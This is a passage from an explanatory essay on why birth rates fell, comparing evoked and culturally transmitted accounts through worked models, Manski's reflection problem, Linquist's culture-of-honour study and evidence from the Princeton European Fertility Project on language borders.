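Kaplan's theory supplies that motive. Kaplan and colleagues propose that parents decide how many children they can afford and then carry out the plan through birth control, "controlled exposure to sex", or both. Contraceptives can still help explain later declines, because they made it easier to postpone a first birth and reduced the number of couples who had more children than they intended.

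This reply is good, but it means the evidence has to show why couples began to want fewer children when they did. France is a hard case. Kaplan and colleagues place the large improvements in public health, and the mortality decline that followed, in the nineteenth century. If French births were already falling before 1800, either the benefit of investing in children rose earlier there or something else set off the decline in births.

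### The shortage of formal theory

Colleran found "almost no theoretical work" on fertility decline that took the mismatch approach, so she left the approach out of the rest of her 2016 review. Defenders can point to Kaplan's models of parental investment, which derive how mortality and the returns to training affect family size. But those models draw as much on economics as on mismatch, and they don't cover explanations based on sex, media or crowding.

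More recent work has done little to fill the gap. Hanson gives each of his explanations a single line. Rotkirch provides a fuller table of cues that may delay or encourage births, but she presents them as hypotheses and says they may not be the main drivers of fertility. She also notes that a pandemic could suppress births through stress, bring them forward by raising mortality, or delay them while people wait for better times. One of these effects could explain almost any change in births after the fact.

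In 1989, Tooby and Cosmides asked evolutionary psychologists to replace vague verbal descriptions with models that specify causes and effects step by step. A model of fertility would have to specify the cue, how the number or timing of births changes with it, and why that response raised fitness in ancestral conditions. The Finnish study included part of such a model, with two cues and a predicted direction for each effect. Nobody has yet done the same for most of the explanations on Hanson's list.

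## What the transmitted account says and predicts

Researchers who study cultural evolution have written more mathematical models of fertility decline than researchers who favor mismatch have, although Colleran found only a modest number. They begin from the idea that people can leave a cultural legacy as well as a genetic one. Boyd and Richerson gave each individual a cultural fitness, which depends on how many people take up the person's ideas and habits. The behavior that is best for cultural fitness may be poor for genetic fitness.

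On the transmitted account, low fertility spreads because people with few children pass their preference for small families to enough of other people's children to make up for having few of their own. A mother of six can pass her views about family size to her six children. A schoolteacher with one child may teach 30 new pupils a year for 30 years, or 900 in all. If only 1 percent of them adopt her preference for a small family, she has passed it to nine people, not counting her own child.

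### What people copy, and from whom

Colleran describes three general types of learning bias. People with a content bias judge a practice on its apparent merits, as when a woman sees that neighbors with two children can afford school fees and decides to have two herself. People with a context bias go by who follows the practice. The usual example is prestige bias, the tendency to copy those whom others respect. People with a frequency-dependent bias go by how common the practice is. One form of this bias is conformity, the tendency to follow the majority.

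People often can't tell which of a successful person's habits produced the success, so they copy several. If that person got ahead by studying for years and marrying late, people who do the same will tend to have fewer children, whether or not they wanted a small family.

Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, describes sociobiologists' objection that if learned behavior tended to lower fitness, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity to learn it. But Boyd and Richerson's point about credulity applies here too, and *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* describes prestige bias as a rule of thumb that presumably raises fitness on average but can lower it for particular behaviors. The objection is stronger over long periods, because selection could eventually favor people who copied more carefully. However, births have been falling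 for only two centuries, or about seven generations, which gives selection little time to act.

Conformity at first slows the spread of a new norm. When only one couple in a hundred stops at two children, conformists keep having large families, but once most couples stop at two, conformists do the same and help complete the change. The number of adopters therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then fast.

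### A worked model

Suppose a share *p* of parents hold a small-family norm and have a fraction *s* fewer children than other parents. If all children first learn from their parents, the norm's share among the children is

*p′* = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sp*).

The children then mix, and those who carry the norm convert others at a rate *h*. If the children meet at random, this adds *h* × *p′* × (1 − *p′*) to the norm's share. While the norm is rare, nearly everyone a carrier meets is a non-carrier, so the share is multiplied by about (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*) each generation. The norm spreads only if this factor is greater than 1.

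If carriers have three children instead of four, *s* is 1/4 and *h* must exceed 1/3. Together, the three children must win over more than one other child to make up for the fourth child their parents didn't have.

If 10 of 1,000 families hold the norm and *h* is 0.5, those 10 have 30 children and the other 990 have 3,960, so the norm's share falls from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The 30 children then convert about 15 others, which raises the share to 1.125 percent. At that pace the norm would take 34 generations, or about 1,000 years, to reach half the population, but whole countries have moved from large families to small ones in a few generations.

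More persuasive carriers would help, but repeated contact helps more. The table starts from 1 percent each time and keeps *s* at 1/4.

| Contact within each generation | Share after 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Generations to pass half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, *h* = 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 34 |
| One round, *h* = 1 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 11 |
| Five rounds, *h* = 0.5 | 5.5% | 27% | 76% | 3 |

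For transmission to lower births quickly, people must therefore influence one another many times in a lifetime, or a few people, such as teachers and broadcasters, must reach many others. Otherwise, the norm must already have been common when births began to fall, or a change in conditions must have led many couples at once to have fewer children, which would make the decline at least partly evoked.

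The model also assumes that carriers convert non-carriers but non-carriers never convert carriers. If people from large families were equally persuasive, the conversions in each direction would cancel out, and the norm would become rarer because its carriers have fewer children. Learning from people other than one's parents therefore doesn't favor small families by itself, and the account must also explain why carriers persuade non-carriers more often than the reverse.

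A population's starting point can also matter. With *s* at 1/4 and *h* at 0.3, the norm dies out if fewer than 40 percent of parents hold it and takes over if more do. Two villages with the same wages, schools and death rates could end up at opposite extremes because one started at 30 percent and the other at 50.

### Why persuasion might run one way

Richerson and Boyd's answer is competition for influential positions. Colleran notes that most people can be parents, but only one person can be a company's chief executive. In a long passage quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Richerson and Boyd argue that modern economies need managers, politicians and other professionals, and that people who put off marriage and children to study and work have an advantage in competing for these jobs. The winners then have a disproportionate influence on what others believe and value.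 In their 1984 model, Richerson and Boyd showed that small differences in people's tendency to become "cultural parents" rather than biological ones could be enough for selection to favor behavior that lowers genetic fitness. Professionals can spread the preference for small families without recommending it, as long as other people see how they live and want the same.

*Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size* (Ihara and Feldman, 2004) models a similar idea with two learned traits. Children learn a preference for education from their parents, and they can learn a preference for a small family from their parents or other adults. The model assumes that children learn more from other adults as education becomes more common, and that adults with fewer children are more likely to hold roles that influence children, for instance because they have more time to pursue such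 roles. Ihara and Feldman found that small families could spread even if people with few children were only slightly overrepresented in these roles, provided that education strongly increased learning from non-parents.

*Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control* (Denton, Kendal and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that Kendal and Ihara (2005) had circulated as a working paper. In it, people pass the idea of contraception to others of their own generation, rather than learning it from teachers. If parents favor neither variant, nobody conforms, and education has no effect, then the idea spreads under the same condition as in the worked model. Here *s* is the loss to a couple in which one partner accepts contraception, because a rare carrier will nearly always marry a non-carrier.

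Education and conformity alter the rate of conversion. Once everyone prefers a high level of education, the rate rises from *h* to *h*(1 + *γ*), where *γ* is the strength of education's effect. Conformity of strength *ψ* multiplies the result by (1 − *ψ*) while the idea is rare. Suppose *s* is 1/4, so the idea spreads only if the rate exceeds 1/3. If *h* is 0.25, the idea dies out. If education doubles the rate to 0.5, the idea spreads, but if conformity then halves the rate, the idea dies out.

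Historically, deaths usually fell before births did. Denton and colleagues reproduce this order in simulations by assuming that education also lowers mortality. Deaths begin to fall as education spreads, and births follow once education is common enough for the idea of contraception to spread. In simulations where the idea could spread without education, births and deaths began to fall together, so the lag depends on assuming that education speeds up social learning. The simulations also cover 330 or 500 generations, so they show how the order of events could arise but not how a country could go through both declines in a century.

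Borenstein and colleagues extended this approach to a network of groups. According to Colleran, they found that a less educated group could adopt low-fertility preferences from other groups at a lower level of education than it would have needed on its own. This could explain why later fertility declines often began in poorer populations than earlier declines did.

All of these models rely on education or status. Newson and colleagues instead assume that people encourage their relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage others to. In a village where most conversations are with relatives, this small bias can maintain a high-fertility norm. When people move away for school or work, they hear less of this encouragement and the norm gradually weakens. The model is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to imitate the rich. But *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*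 (Alvergne and Stevens, 2021) found little evidence that relatives discourage contraception. In a Tanzanian population, women with maternal kin around them were more likely to use it, and in a Gambian one the presence of kin made no difference.

### Whether low fertility can last

If people tend to have families about as large as the ones they grew up in, people from large families should gradually make up more of the population. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, asked whether this would push birth rates back up. In their first model, people inherit a preference for a low- or high-fertility lifestyle from their parents, and 80 percent initially prefer low fertility. The low-fertility lifestyle spreads at first because people also pick up behavior from peers. But when children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, the high-fertility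 type always takes over eventually.

The worked model gives an idea of how long this might take. Suppose 1 percent of the population always have four children and never convert, while everyone else has three. If all the resistant group's children stay in it, the group makes up half the population after 16 generations, or nearly 500 years.

In Kolk and colleagues' second model, people can have several preferences that affect fertility, and new lifestyles keep appearing. A family that resists one reason to have few children may not resist the next. For example, the descendants of people who were unmoved by careers might put off having children so they can travel. Low fertility can then persist, but only if new lifestyles continue to appear quickly.

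Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) showed in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that low fertility can persist without this constant supply of new lifestyles, because children can leave the high-fertility group. They count only daughters, so a rate of 1 replaces the population. If high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters and 80 percent of those daughters stay in the group, 100 mothers have 120 daughters but only 96 remain. Unless enough people join from outside, the group shrinks even though its women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

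In the fuller example, people can join the high-fertility group. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of those daughters switch to high fertility. About three-quarters of the population end up in the high-fertility group, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3 percent a generation.

Arenberg and colleagues also question whether today's high-fertility groups will keep having large families. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, the number of children women had by age 30 fell across birth cohorts from 1950 to 1989. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but completed families shrank by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

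It therefore matters how closely children's family sizes follow their parents'. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites an early study of the British upper classes that found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21. Kolk and colleagues describe the link as substantial and growing. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related* reports that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was about half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. A correlation also doesn't show that children learned their preferences at home, because parents and children share genes and often live in similar circumstances.

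These results make a rebound in births possible but far from certain. Selection can favor large families within a population while careers, schools and friends continue to lead the children of those families to have smaller families themselves.

### Predictions

The transmitted account predicts that birth rates will follow social contact. Fertility should fall earlier in a village with many ties to a low-fertility town than in an equally poor village without them. A language border should slow the spread of low fertility even where wages and schools are the same on both sides. In the age-structured model of Fogarty and colleagues, which Colleran reviews, the spread of norms doesn't lower fertility where people can learn little from their peers.

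The Amish and Hutterites, Anabaptist communities in North America, are the usual example. Both became fairly wealthy but kept having large families, and the passage quoted in *Hail Richerson & Boyd* attributes this to customs that block the spread of outside values. That fits the prediction, but the same customs also keep most members out of lengthy education and professional careers. On Kaplan's theory, which links small families to the rewards of training, parents in these communities would have less reason to have few children even if they heard the arguments for small families.

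Ancestry should matter too, because people learn some norms from their parents and others in the community where they grew up. Groups with a common history should remain somewhat alike after their circumstances diverge, and migrants should keep some of their old habits, particularly if they settle among people from the same place. If only a few influential people shape a group's norms, chance can also create differences between groups that local conditions don't explain.

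The transmitted account predicts that birth rates will often lag behind changes in conditions. Conformity can delay a decline for years after small families become advantageous, then speed it up once small families are common. A delay alone is weak evidence for transmission, because an evoked response can also be slow if its cue acts in childhood. It is better evidence if its length depends on how closely a group is connected to people who already have small families.

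If low fertility is transmitted, it should also spread between people in different economic circumstances. A farming couple might decide to have two children because the doctor and the teacher have two, even though extra schooling would do little for the couple's own children. On a purely evoked account, the couple would choose a smaller family only if their own circumstances changed. Under the transmitted account, reversing the economic change might not restore large families, because a small-family norm can sustain itself once most people hold it.

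To test any of these predictions, researchers must measure contact or inherited norms separately from births. If they use "culture" to explain every difference that income can't, the transmitted account becomes as hard to refute as a mismatch explanation that doesn't specify the cue.

### The assumption about high-status people

Many of these models assume that high-status people already have fewer children. Colleran points out that this leaves unexplained why they started having fewer. For most of human history, wealth and status generally went with more children, so copying successful people should have spread large families.

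A model of how a norm spreads can reasonably leave out how the norm began, but this limits what the model can explain. If rich families began having fewer children because schooling had become more valuable, the decline began as a response to conditions, and transmission explains only what happened afterwards.

Richerson and Boyd's argument about professional roles offers an explanation of why ambitious people would delay having children before there was anyone to copy. But it requires an economy with many such roles, open to competition, and people who want status enough to have fewer children for it. Evolutionary psychologists would call that willingness a mismatch. The evoked and transmitted accounts overlap here, and they differ mainly over people who had small families even though doing so never improved their own prospects.

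There is also little evidence yet that prestige spreads low fertility in the way these models assume. Alvergne and Stevens say that no direct causal evidence is available that prestige-biased copying does so. They add that contraception has spread slowly in the early stages of fertility decline, which is evidence against such copying at that point. Perhaps people don't copy small families until having fewer children visibly helps someone to get ahead. Researchers have also usually mapped only part of people's social networks, so they could have missed some of the copying.

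Even if people imitate the successful, it may be hard to tell what they are imitating. Colleran notes that they might deliberately choose small families because they have seen that these help people prosper, or they might copy other habits and have few children as a by-product. For example, a student could follow an admired teacher into a long degree and have her only child at 38 without copying anything about the teacher's family life.

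## Choosing observations that can separate the two

Suppose researchers find that women whose neighbors have small families usually have small families themselves. The women may be copying one another, as the transmitted account predicts, or responding separately to the same wages, schools and death rates, as the evoked account predicts. Or people who already wanted few children may have moved to the same streets.

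### The reflection problem

In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Manski (2006) calls this the reflection problem. He compares it to seeing a person and a mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knows nothing about mirrors can't tell, however long they watch, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

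For example, take two villages. In the first, local jobs reward two years of schooling and women average five births. In the second, jobs reward eight years and women average two births. Let *S* be the years of schooling that pay off and *Y* the village's average number of births. Either of these rules could describe what couples do:

- Without copying, births = 6 − 0.5*S*.
- With copying, births = 0.5*Y* + 3 − 0.25*S*.

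Under the second rule, couples respond half as strongly to the value of schooling, but they also follow their neighbors. The average couple has *Y* births, so *Y* = 0.5*Y* + 3 − 0.25*S*, which simplifies to *Y* = 6 − 0.5*S*. The two rules therefore predict the same average for these villages and any others a researcher might add. Their predictions differ only for couples whose conditions are unlike their neighbors'.

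| Where the couple lives | Jobs open to the couple | Births without copying | Births with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First village | First village's | 5 | 5 |
| Second village | Second village's | 2 | 2 |
| First village | Second village's | 2 | 3.5 |
| Second village | First village's | 5 | 3.5 |

Manski (1991) proved in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* that if everyone in a group faces the same conditions and the effects are linear, almost any strength of copying fits the data. Researchers also have to know in advance whose behavior people respond to, because they can't infer it from the behavior itself. Manski thinks this is why many economists can keep explaining behavior by individual circumstances, and many sociologists by social influence, without the data ruling out either explanation.

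People's tendency to befriend others like themselves (homophily) makes the problem harder. Two students may become friends because they both care a lot about their careers, and 15 years later each may have one child. It would look as though one had influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that researchers generally can't separate influence from homophily unless they make strong assumptions or have measured the right traits. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), the available network data are very unlikely to include enough of those traits. Shalizi and Thomas also show that researchers can't identify influence by checking whether one friend's behavior predicts the other's better than the reverse.

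Imitation can also be mistaken for an effect of people's traits. In Shalizi and Thomas's examples, simple imitation produces a correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even though the traits don't incline anyone toward those choices. If Methodists talk mostly to other Methodists, a chance fashion for having two children could look like a consequence of Methodism.

### Linquist's method and the culture of honor

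The two village rules gave different answers once a couple's conditions differed from their neighbors'. The philosopher Linquist (2016), in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, uses the same principle to compare theories of culture. He identifies the factor that each theory supposes makes groups differ, then looks for a sample in which these factors vary separately.

His case is the culture of honor, in which people expect a man to answer certain insults with violence. Among the FulBe, who herd cattle in Cameroon, insults to a man's parents are especially serious. An ethnographer whom Linquist quotes reported that a third of the prisoners in one provincial capital had stabbed to death someone who insulted their mother. The usual explanation is that thieves can easily drive off a herd and the police are far away, so a herder benefits from being known as someone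 who will fight. Farmers stay in one place and need their neighbors' help with the harvest, so a quick temper does them more harm.

Evolutionary psychologists would say that herding evokes the quick temper. On Linquist's reading, the temper should then appear wherever people herd, whatever their norms, and soon after farmers take up herding.

Boyd and Richerson's dual inheritance theory treats genes and learned culture as two interacting systems of inheritance. Linquist thinks it predicts that a quick temper will go with one or a few particular norms. He models this prediction on the ability of some adults to digest fresh milk. In a study of 62 cultures, Holden and Mace found that this ability was common where people consumed a lot of lactose, the sugar in milk. They could rule out sunlight and dry climates as causes because their sample included cultures in which these varied separately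 from lactose consumption.

The third theory is cultural niche construction, the idea that people build a social environment that then shapes those who grow up in it. Linquist reserves the term for sets of norms that reinforce one another. For example, parents might praise a boy for hitting back, older boys might take him on mock raids, and men might laugh at him if he ignored an insult. If this theory is right, the temper should be found where the whole set of norms is found and persist if any one norm is lost.

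Linquist also considers memetics, the view that ideas spread regardless of their effect on fitness. It predicts that quick tempers will be as common among farmers as among herders, and that they will persist even where they do harm. Of the four, memetics is the closest to the transmitted account of low fertility.

These predictions can overlap. If herding evokes the norms as well as the temper, the evoked account also predicts that the two will occur together. Linquist therefore thinks that, short of finding the genes involved, the best evidence against the evoked account would be a people who live in the conditions that should evoke the temper but lack it.

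Linquist tested the method on 8,441 ethnographic passages, which anthropologists had already sorted by subject, about five herding societies, eight horticultural (small-scale farming) societies and seven intensive farming societies. Quarrels and insults within the group accounted for 34.5 percent of the passages on herders, 19.2 percent on horticulturalists and 23 percent on intensive farmers. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Passages on social control, many of which described ways of discouraging violence, were most common for horticulturalists (9 percent, against about 3 percent for each of the others), but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. He had also expected violent and verbal offenses against individuals to be more common among herders, but found no significant difference.

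This is weak evidence. Linquist examined 18 topics, so chance alone would produce about one result significant at the one-in-20 level, although he had predicted the result on quarrels beforehand. The percentages also reflect what ethnographers wrote about, and ethnographers may have been more interested in herders' quarrels than in farmers'. Linquist calls the work a pilot study and notes that he could not control for shared ancestry among the societies.

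Linquist rejects memetics because quarrels were associated with herding. He favors niche construction, partly because of the Saami of Scandinavia, who herd reindeer and quarrel often but, according to one ethnographer, punish children for fighting. He argues that if herding evoked child-rearing norms, all herders should encourage aggression, and he suggests that other parts of Saami life make up for the missing norm. But the Saami also fit the view that herding evokes the temper itself, since they quarrel as other herders do even though their parents teach them not to fight. To choose between these readings, a researcher would need to know which other norms the Saami have, or how quickly tempers change when farmers become herders. Linquist couldn't get the historical data for the second test.

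Of the four theories, only memetics predicts no link between behavior and conditions, so finding a link doesn't rule out the other theories that involve transmission.

### Five kinds of test

The table applies this reasoning to family size. For each account, it lists the result that would favor that account and how a supporter of the other could explain the result.

| Observation | Result favoring the evoked account | How transmission could explain it | Result favoring the transmitted account | How evoked responses could explain it |
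|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions, different ancestry | Family sizes are similar | The groups have copied each other | Family sizes differ | The groups differ in a condition nobody measured |
| Same ancestry, different conditions | Family sizes differ | Each branch has learned from new neighbors | Family sizes stay similar | The cue that matters is the same in both places |
| Messages change suddenly, conditions don't | Births don't change | People distrust the messenger, or conformity delays the change | Births change | The message told people about real costs or opportunities, or contained an evolved cue such as pictures of babies |
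| Conditions change suddenly, messages don't | Births change after the delay the cue implies | A few couples adjust and others copy them | Births hardly change | The cue acts in childhood, or people expect the change to be brief |
| Comparison across many societies | Births follow conditions, whatever the ancestry | Each society's norms have adapted to its conditions | Births follow ancestry and contact | Related and neighboring societies also share conditions |

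*Identifying culture as cause* (Lonati, Lalive and Efferson, 2024) describes a Swiss study of unemployment that resembles the first test. The border between German speakers and speakers of French or Italian runs through several cantons (Switzerland's self-governing regions), so people on both sides can share a canton's laws and institutions. Eugster and colleagues compared job seekers who lived within 50 kilometers of this border by road. Those on the French and Italian side stayed unemployed longer, and measured differences in qualifications, wages and other circumstances seemed too small to explain this. But people may have chosen which side to live on. The design also can't show which attitude matters, or whether job seekers learned it from their parents or their neighbors. A study of births along the same border would have the same limits.

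Robert Edgerton's fieldwork in East Africa, which Linquist describes, is an example of the second test. Edgerton questioned people from four tribes, each of which had herding and farming communities living fairly far apart. On many questions about values and temperament, herders from different tribes gave similar answers, which differed from those of farmers. This suggests that way of life mattered more than tribal tradition for those questions. However, each herding community could have developed suitable norms over generations and taught them to its children, so the result doesn't show that herding evoked the values directly.

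Sudden changes usually provide better evidence than comparisons between places at a single time, because a fixed difference, such as poor soil, can't by itself explain why births fell in one decade and not the one before. But something else may have changed in the same years, so a researcher needs a similar group that the change didn't reach, ideally because a lottery decided who got the message or the money. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, argues that research on social influence needs richer data, including experiments, to make sustained progress.

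Comparisons across many societies are the easiest to explain in more than one way. Hyafil and Baumard (2022), in *Evoked and transmitted culture models*, treat the number of children as a typical case of evoked culture, though they think norms probably matter too. They note that as countries such as Iran and South Korea developed, births fell rapidly from six per woman to two, whatever the country's religious tradition. But both governments also campaigned for smaller families, so the two countries shared a message as well as economic growth. Hyafil and Baumard propose using records over time to estimate how far a trait depends on its own past, on neighboring regions and on conditions. They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer.

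When someone explains away a result that counts against an account, the explanation usually has other consequences that researchers can test. Suppose German- and French-speaking villages have different birth rates, and someone attributes this to unmeasured differences in rent. If rent is the cause, birth rates should also vary with rent among German speakers alone, and the explanation fails if they don't.

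### Origin, spread and maintenance

The two accounts may also be right about different parts of the same decline. Colleran separates the origin of low fertility from its spread and its maintenance, and argues that each may have different causes. She lists mismatch and Kaplan's embodied-capital theory under origin, the copying of prestigious people under spread, and the constant supply of new lifestyles in Kolk and colleagues' model under maintenance. But these stages don't correspond exactly to the two accounts, because under origin she also lists competition for influential jobs and the declining influence of relatives, which are both explanations from cultural evolution.

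In a hypothetical town, a new factory pays educated workers well. Clerks' families, who can afford school fees, begin to stop at two children. Twenty years later, farmers who have no chance of a factory job copy the clerks because they admire them. Then the factory closes, but families stay small because everyone expects them to be. A researcher who arrived in the first decade would find couples responding to wages, while one who arrived in the third would find them following their neighbors. Each finding would be correct but would explain only part of the decline.

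Linquist similarly distinguishes the origin of the culture of honor in the American South from its persistence. The culture outlasted both herding and the absence of central authority. Copying might explain why it persisted, even if something else explains its origin.

Colleran thinks the stage of the fertility decline may also explain why studies disagree. Behavioral ecologists have mostly worked in populations early in the decline, where evidence of social transmission has been hard to find. Similar studies at later stages have found strong effects consistent with it. But the early results are ambiguous. If very few women in a village use contraception and the users aren't friends, social learning may be unimportant. Or nearly everyone may be conforming to an older norm against contraception, in which case social learning keeps the number of users low.

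Dividing the fertility decline into stages doesn't settle the dispute, because the stage a case belongs to can depend on which account is assumed. If a country's births fell a century after its neighbors', the fall may be a late part of a single spread under the transmitted account, or a separate decline that started when schooling began to raise earnings there under the evoked account. Researchers can make progress by checking whether births fell first among families whose own prospects had changed or among those with the most contact abroad. But these are often the same families, particularly where the people with new prospects are also the most educated.

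### What education measures

Researchers often use education to represent economic conditions. It is a form of embodied capital in Kaplan's theory, and educated women give up more income when they stay at home with a baby. But Colleran points out that education also exposes people to new ideas, through other people and the mass media, and may give them better information. The finding that educated women have fewer children therefore fits both accounts. Some of the effect may also arise simply because educated women start families later.

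Village averages are even harder to interpret. If women with no schooling have fewer children in villages where many others have been to school, they may have learned from educated neighbors. But those villages may also have better clinics and more jobs.

Adjusting for education doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose women in one religious group average four children and women in another average three, but the gap shrinks to 0.2 when a researcher compares women with equal schooling. Religious norms may still explain more than a fifth of the original gap. If the second group's preachers urge parents to educate their daughters, the difference in schooling is itself partly transmitted, and the adjustment removes some of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. If the second group has more schooling only because it lives near better schools, the adjustment is appropriate. Lonati and colleagues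 recommend adjusting only for things that came before the cultural trait, but they note that researchers often don't know which came first.

A better test would use cases in which the economic value of schooling changes separately from its content. If employers began paying graduates more while the same children went to the same schools and learned the same things, a fall in births would support Kaplan's theory. If births fell after new teachers with small families arrived, with no change in the economic value of schooling, that would support transmission.

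## Comparing regions: fertility decline in nineteenth-century Europe

Some neighboring regions of nineteenth-century Europe had similar schools and work but different languages. Researchers can compare these regions to check whether language borders slowed the spread of small families, as the transmitted-culture account predicts.

### The Princeton European Fertility Project

Most research on this question uses birth statistics for the provinces of Europe that the demographer Ansley Coale and his colleagues at Princeton University began assembling in the 1960s and 1970s. The data eventually covered 775 regions in 25 countries between 1831 and 1970. Coale wanted to test the classical theory of the demographic transition, which attributed falling birth rates to modernization. *Two Statistical Problems in the Princeton Project on the European Fertility Transition* (Brown and Guinnane 2003) reports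 that he noted as early as 1967 that the data did not support the theory.

The project's main measure is the index of marital fertility, *Ig*. It compares the births of married women in a province with the births that Hutterite women of the same ages would have had. The Hutterites serve as the yardstick because they don't limit births and have very high, well-documented fertility. In symbols,

*Ig* = *B* / Σ(*mₐ* × *Fₐ*),

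where *B* is the year's births to married women, *mₐ* is the number of married women in age group *a*, and *Fₐ* is the yearly number of births per Hutterite wife of that age. *Fₐ* is 0.55 at ages 20 to 24 and falls to 0.06 at ages 45 to 49.

Suppose a small district has 1,000 wives: 200 aged 20 to 24, 300 aged 25 to 29, 300 aged 30 to 34, and 200 aged 35 to 39. Hutterite wives of these ages would have about 476 births a year. If the district's wives have 333, its *Ig* is 333/476, or 0.70. The index counts only married women and allows for their ages, so late marriage doesn't lower it. This matters in Europe, where people had long kept births down by marrying late or not at all.

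Coale thought that before the transition, couples did not stop having children once they had a certain number. *Ig* still varied between provinces, from about 0.5 to nearly 1, because women breastfed for different lengths of time and some couples spent long periods apart. He therefore dated the transition by comparing each province with its own earlier level, and counted it as under way once *Ig* had fallen by 10 percent. In the example, that is a fall from 0.70 to 0.63, or about 33 fewer births a year. He chose this threshold because marital fertility that had fallen that far never recovered.

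By this rule, 53 percent of the provinces began their transition between 1890 and 1920. Members of the project argued that no single economic cause could have acted on such different economies at nearly the same time, and concluded that new ideas about family size had spread between regions. But a change that reached most of Europe in those decades, such as better sanitation, could also have produced similar dates.

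The order of the declines is more informative. Spolaore, in *Modern Fertility*, lists these dates from the project's data:

| Population | Start of the transition |
|---|---|
| France | 1827 |
| French-speaking (Walloon) Belgium | 1875 |
| Catalonia | 1875 |
| Switzerland | 1887 |
| Germany | 1888 |
| England | 1892 |
| Brittany | 1905 |
| Dutch-speaking (Flemish) Belgium | 1905 |
| Basque Country | 1930 |

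England industrialized first, but its fertility began to fall more than 60 years after France's. Fertility in Brittany, which belonged to France but had its own Celtic language, began to fall in the same decade as in Flanders. The date given for France is too late, because French births were already falling when the project's records began.

### Neighbors who spoke different languages

Belgium provides the closest comparison. Ron Lesthaeghe, who wrote the project's study of the country, paired 70 Walloon villages with nearby Flemish villages in similar economic conditions. *Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) reports that fertility fell first in the Walloon village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average 20 years earlier. Lesthaeghe noted that Walloons and Flemings who lived side by side seldom married each other and did not adopt each other's attitudes to fertility.

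Pairs of cities show similar gaps. In the table, linguistic distance is the number of steps between the local language and French on the language family tree.

| City | Linguistic distance from French | Literacy in 1880 | Start of the transition | Average *Ig*, 1881–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liège | 0 | 59% | 1875 | 0.50 |
| Bruges | 9 | 61% | 1905 | 0.80 |
| Barcelona | 3 | 43% | 1865 | 0.46 |
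| Bilbao | 10 | 46% | 1925 | 0.71 |

Literacy can't explain either gap, since it was slightly higher in the city that changed later. But two cities with the same literacy can differ in wages, rents or the kind of work available to women, so the village pairs are better evidence.

If two villages really offered couples the same opportunities and risks, small and large families could not both have maximized genetic fitness. Couples in at least one village were leaving fewer descendants than they could have, and Swedish records suggest that these were the couples with small families.

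### Measuring distance from French

Spolaore and Wacziarg extended the comparison to all of Europe. They matched the project's 775 regions to 275 languages and dialects, using a map of what people spoke in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They matched southern France, for example, to Occitan or Provençal, although few people there speak either language today. They placed each language on its family tree and counted the branches it did not share with the French of Paris. Italian shares four of ten branches, so its distance is 6. The average region's distance was 7.4.

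They treat this number as a rough measure of general social distance. Languages diverge when populations separate, so people who speak distant languages also tend to differ in customs and values, and have less reason to trust or imitate one another.

Their model combines economic incentives with social pressure. A couple gains a benefit *b* from each child, has costs that rise with family size at a rate *c*, and faces a social penalty *σ* for each birth they prevent. The couple's best number of children is (*b* + *σ*)/*c*, capped at the number they would have without birth control. Suppose that cap is 7, *c* is 1 and *σ* is 5. If *b* falls from 5 to 3 because children have become less useful, the formula gives 10 and then 8, so the couple has 7 children either way. If *σ* then drops to 1, they have 4. A change in economic conditions may therefore have no visible effect on family size until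 the norm against birth control weakens.

In the model, each household gives up the old norm once enough others have, and gives less weight to people who are more socially distant. If households in one region give the French example a third of its full weight and those in another give it a fifth, the first region completes the change in three periods and the second in five. The link between social distance and fertility should be strong while the change is spreading and fade as the last regions catch up.

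### The results

Spolaore and Wacziarg compared regions within the same country, so differences between national laws or governments could not explain the result. After they controlled for geography, each extra step of linguistic distance from French was associated with a fertility transition about 2.2 years later. A difference of nine steps, the distance between Liège and Bruges, would correspond to a delay of about 20 years.

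Marital fertility (*Ig*) was also higher in regions further from French. Between 1871 and 1900, each step away was associated with an *Ig* about 0.02 higher, or 0.18 over nine steps. A region one standard deviation further from French (about three steps) had marital fertility half a standard deviation higher. For 1931 to 1960, that difference had fallen to 16 percent of a standard deviation.

Fertility was also lower in regions with more towns, denser populations, higher literacy and fewer infant deaths. When Spolaore and Wacziarg added these economic measures one at a time for 1871 to 1900, each had a standardized effect of 11 to 13 percent. Closeness to coal, which they used as a sign of early industry, had an effect of about 8 percent. The effect of linguistic distance stayed between 36 and 63 percent, depending mainly on which regions had the necessary data. With every control included,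 the sample shrank to 176 regions in three countries.

They also checked whether small families might have spread from England along with industry. When they included distance from both French and English, distance from French had a standardized effect of 26 to 42 percent on the date of the transition, while the effect of distance from English never exceeded 10 percent. They repeated the test with other regions' languages in place of English, 699 in all, and the effect of French remained statistically significant every time. Leaving France out of the sample weakened the effect on dates but did not remove it.

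### A barrier or a lasting difference

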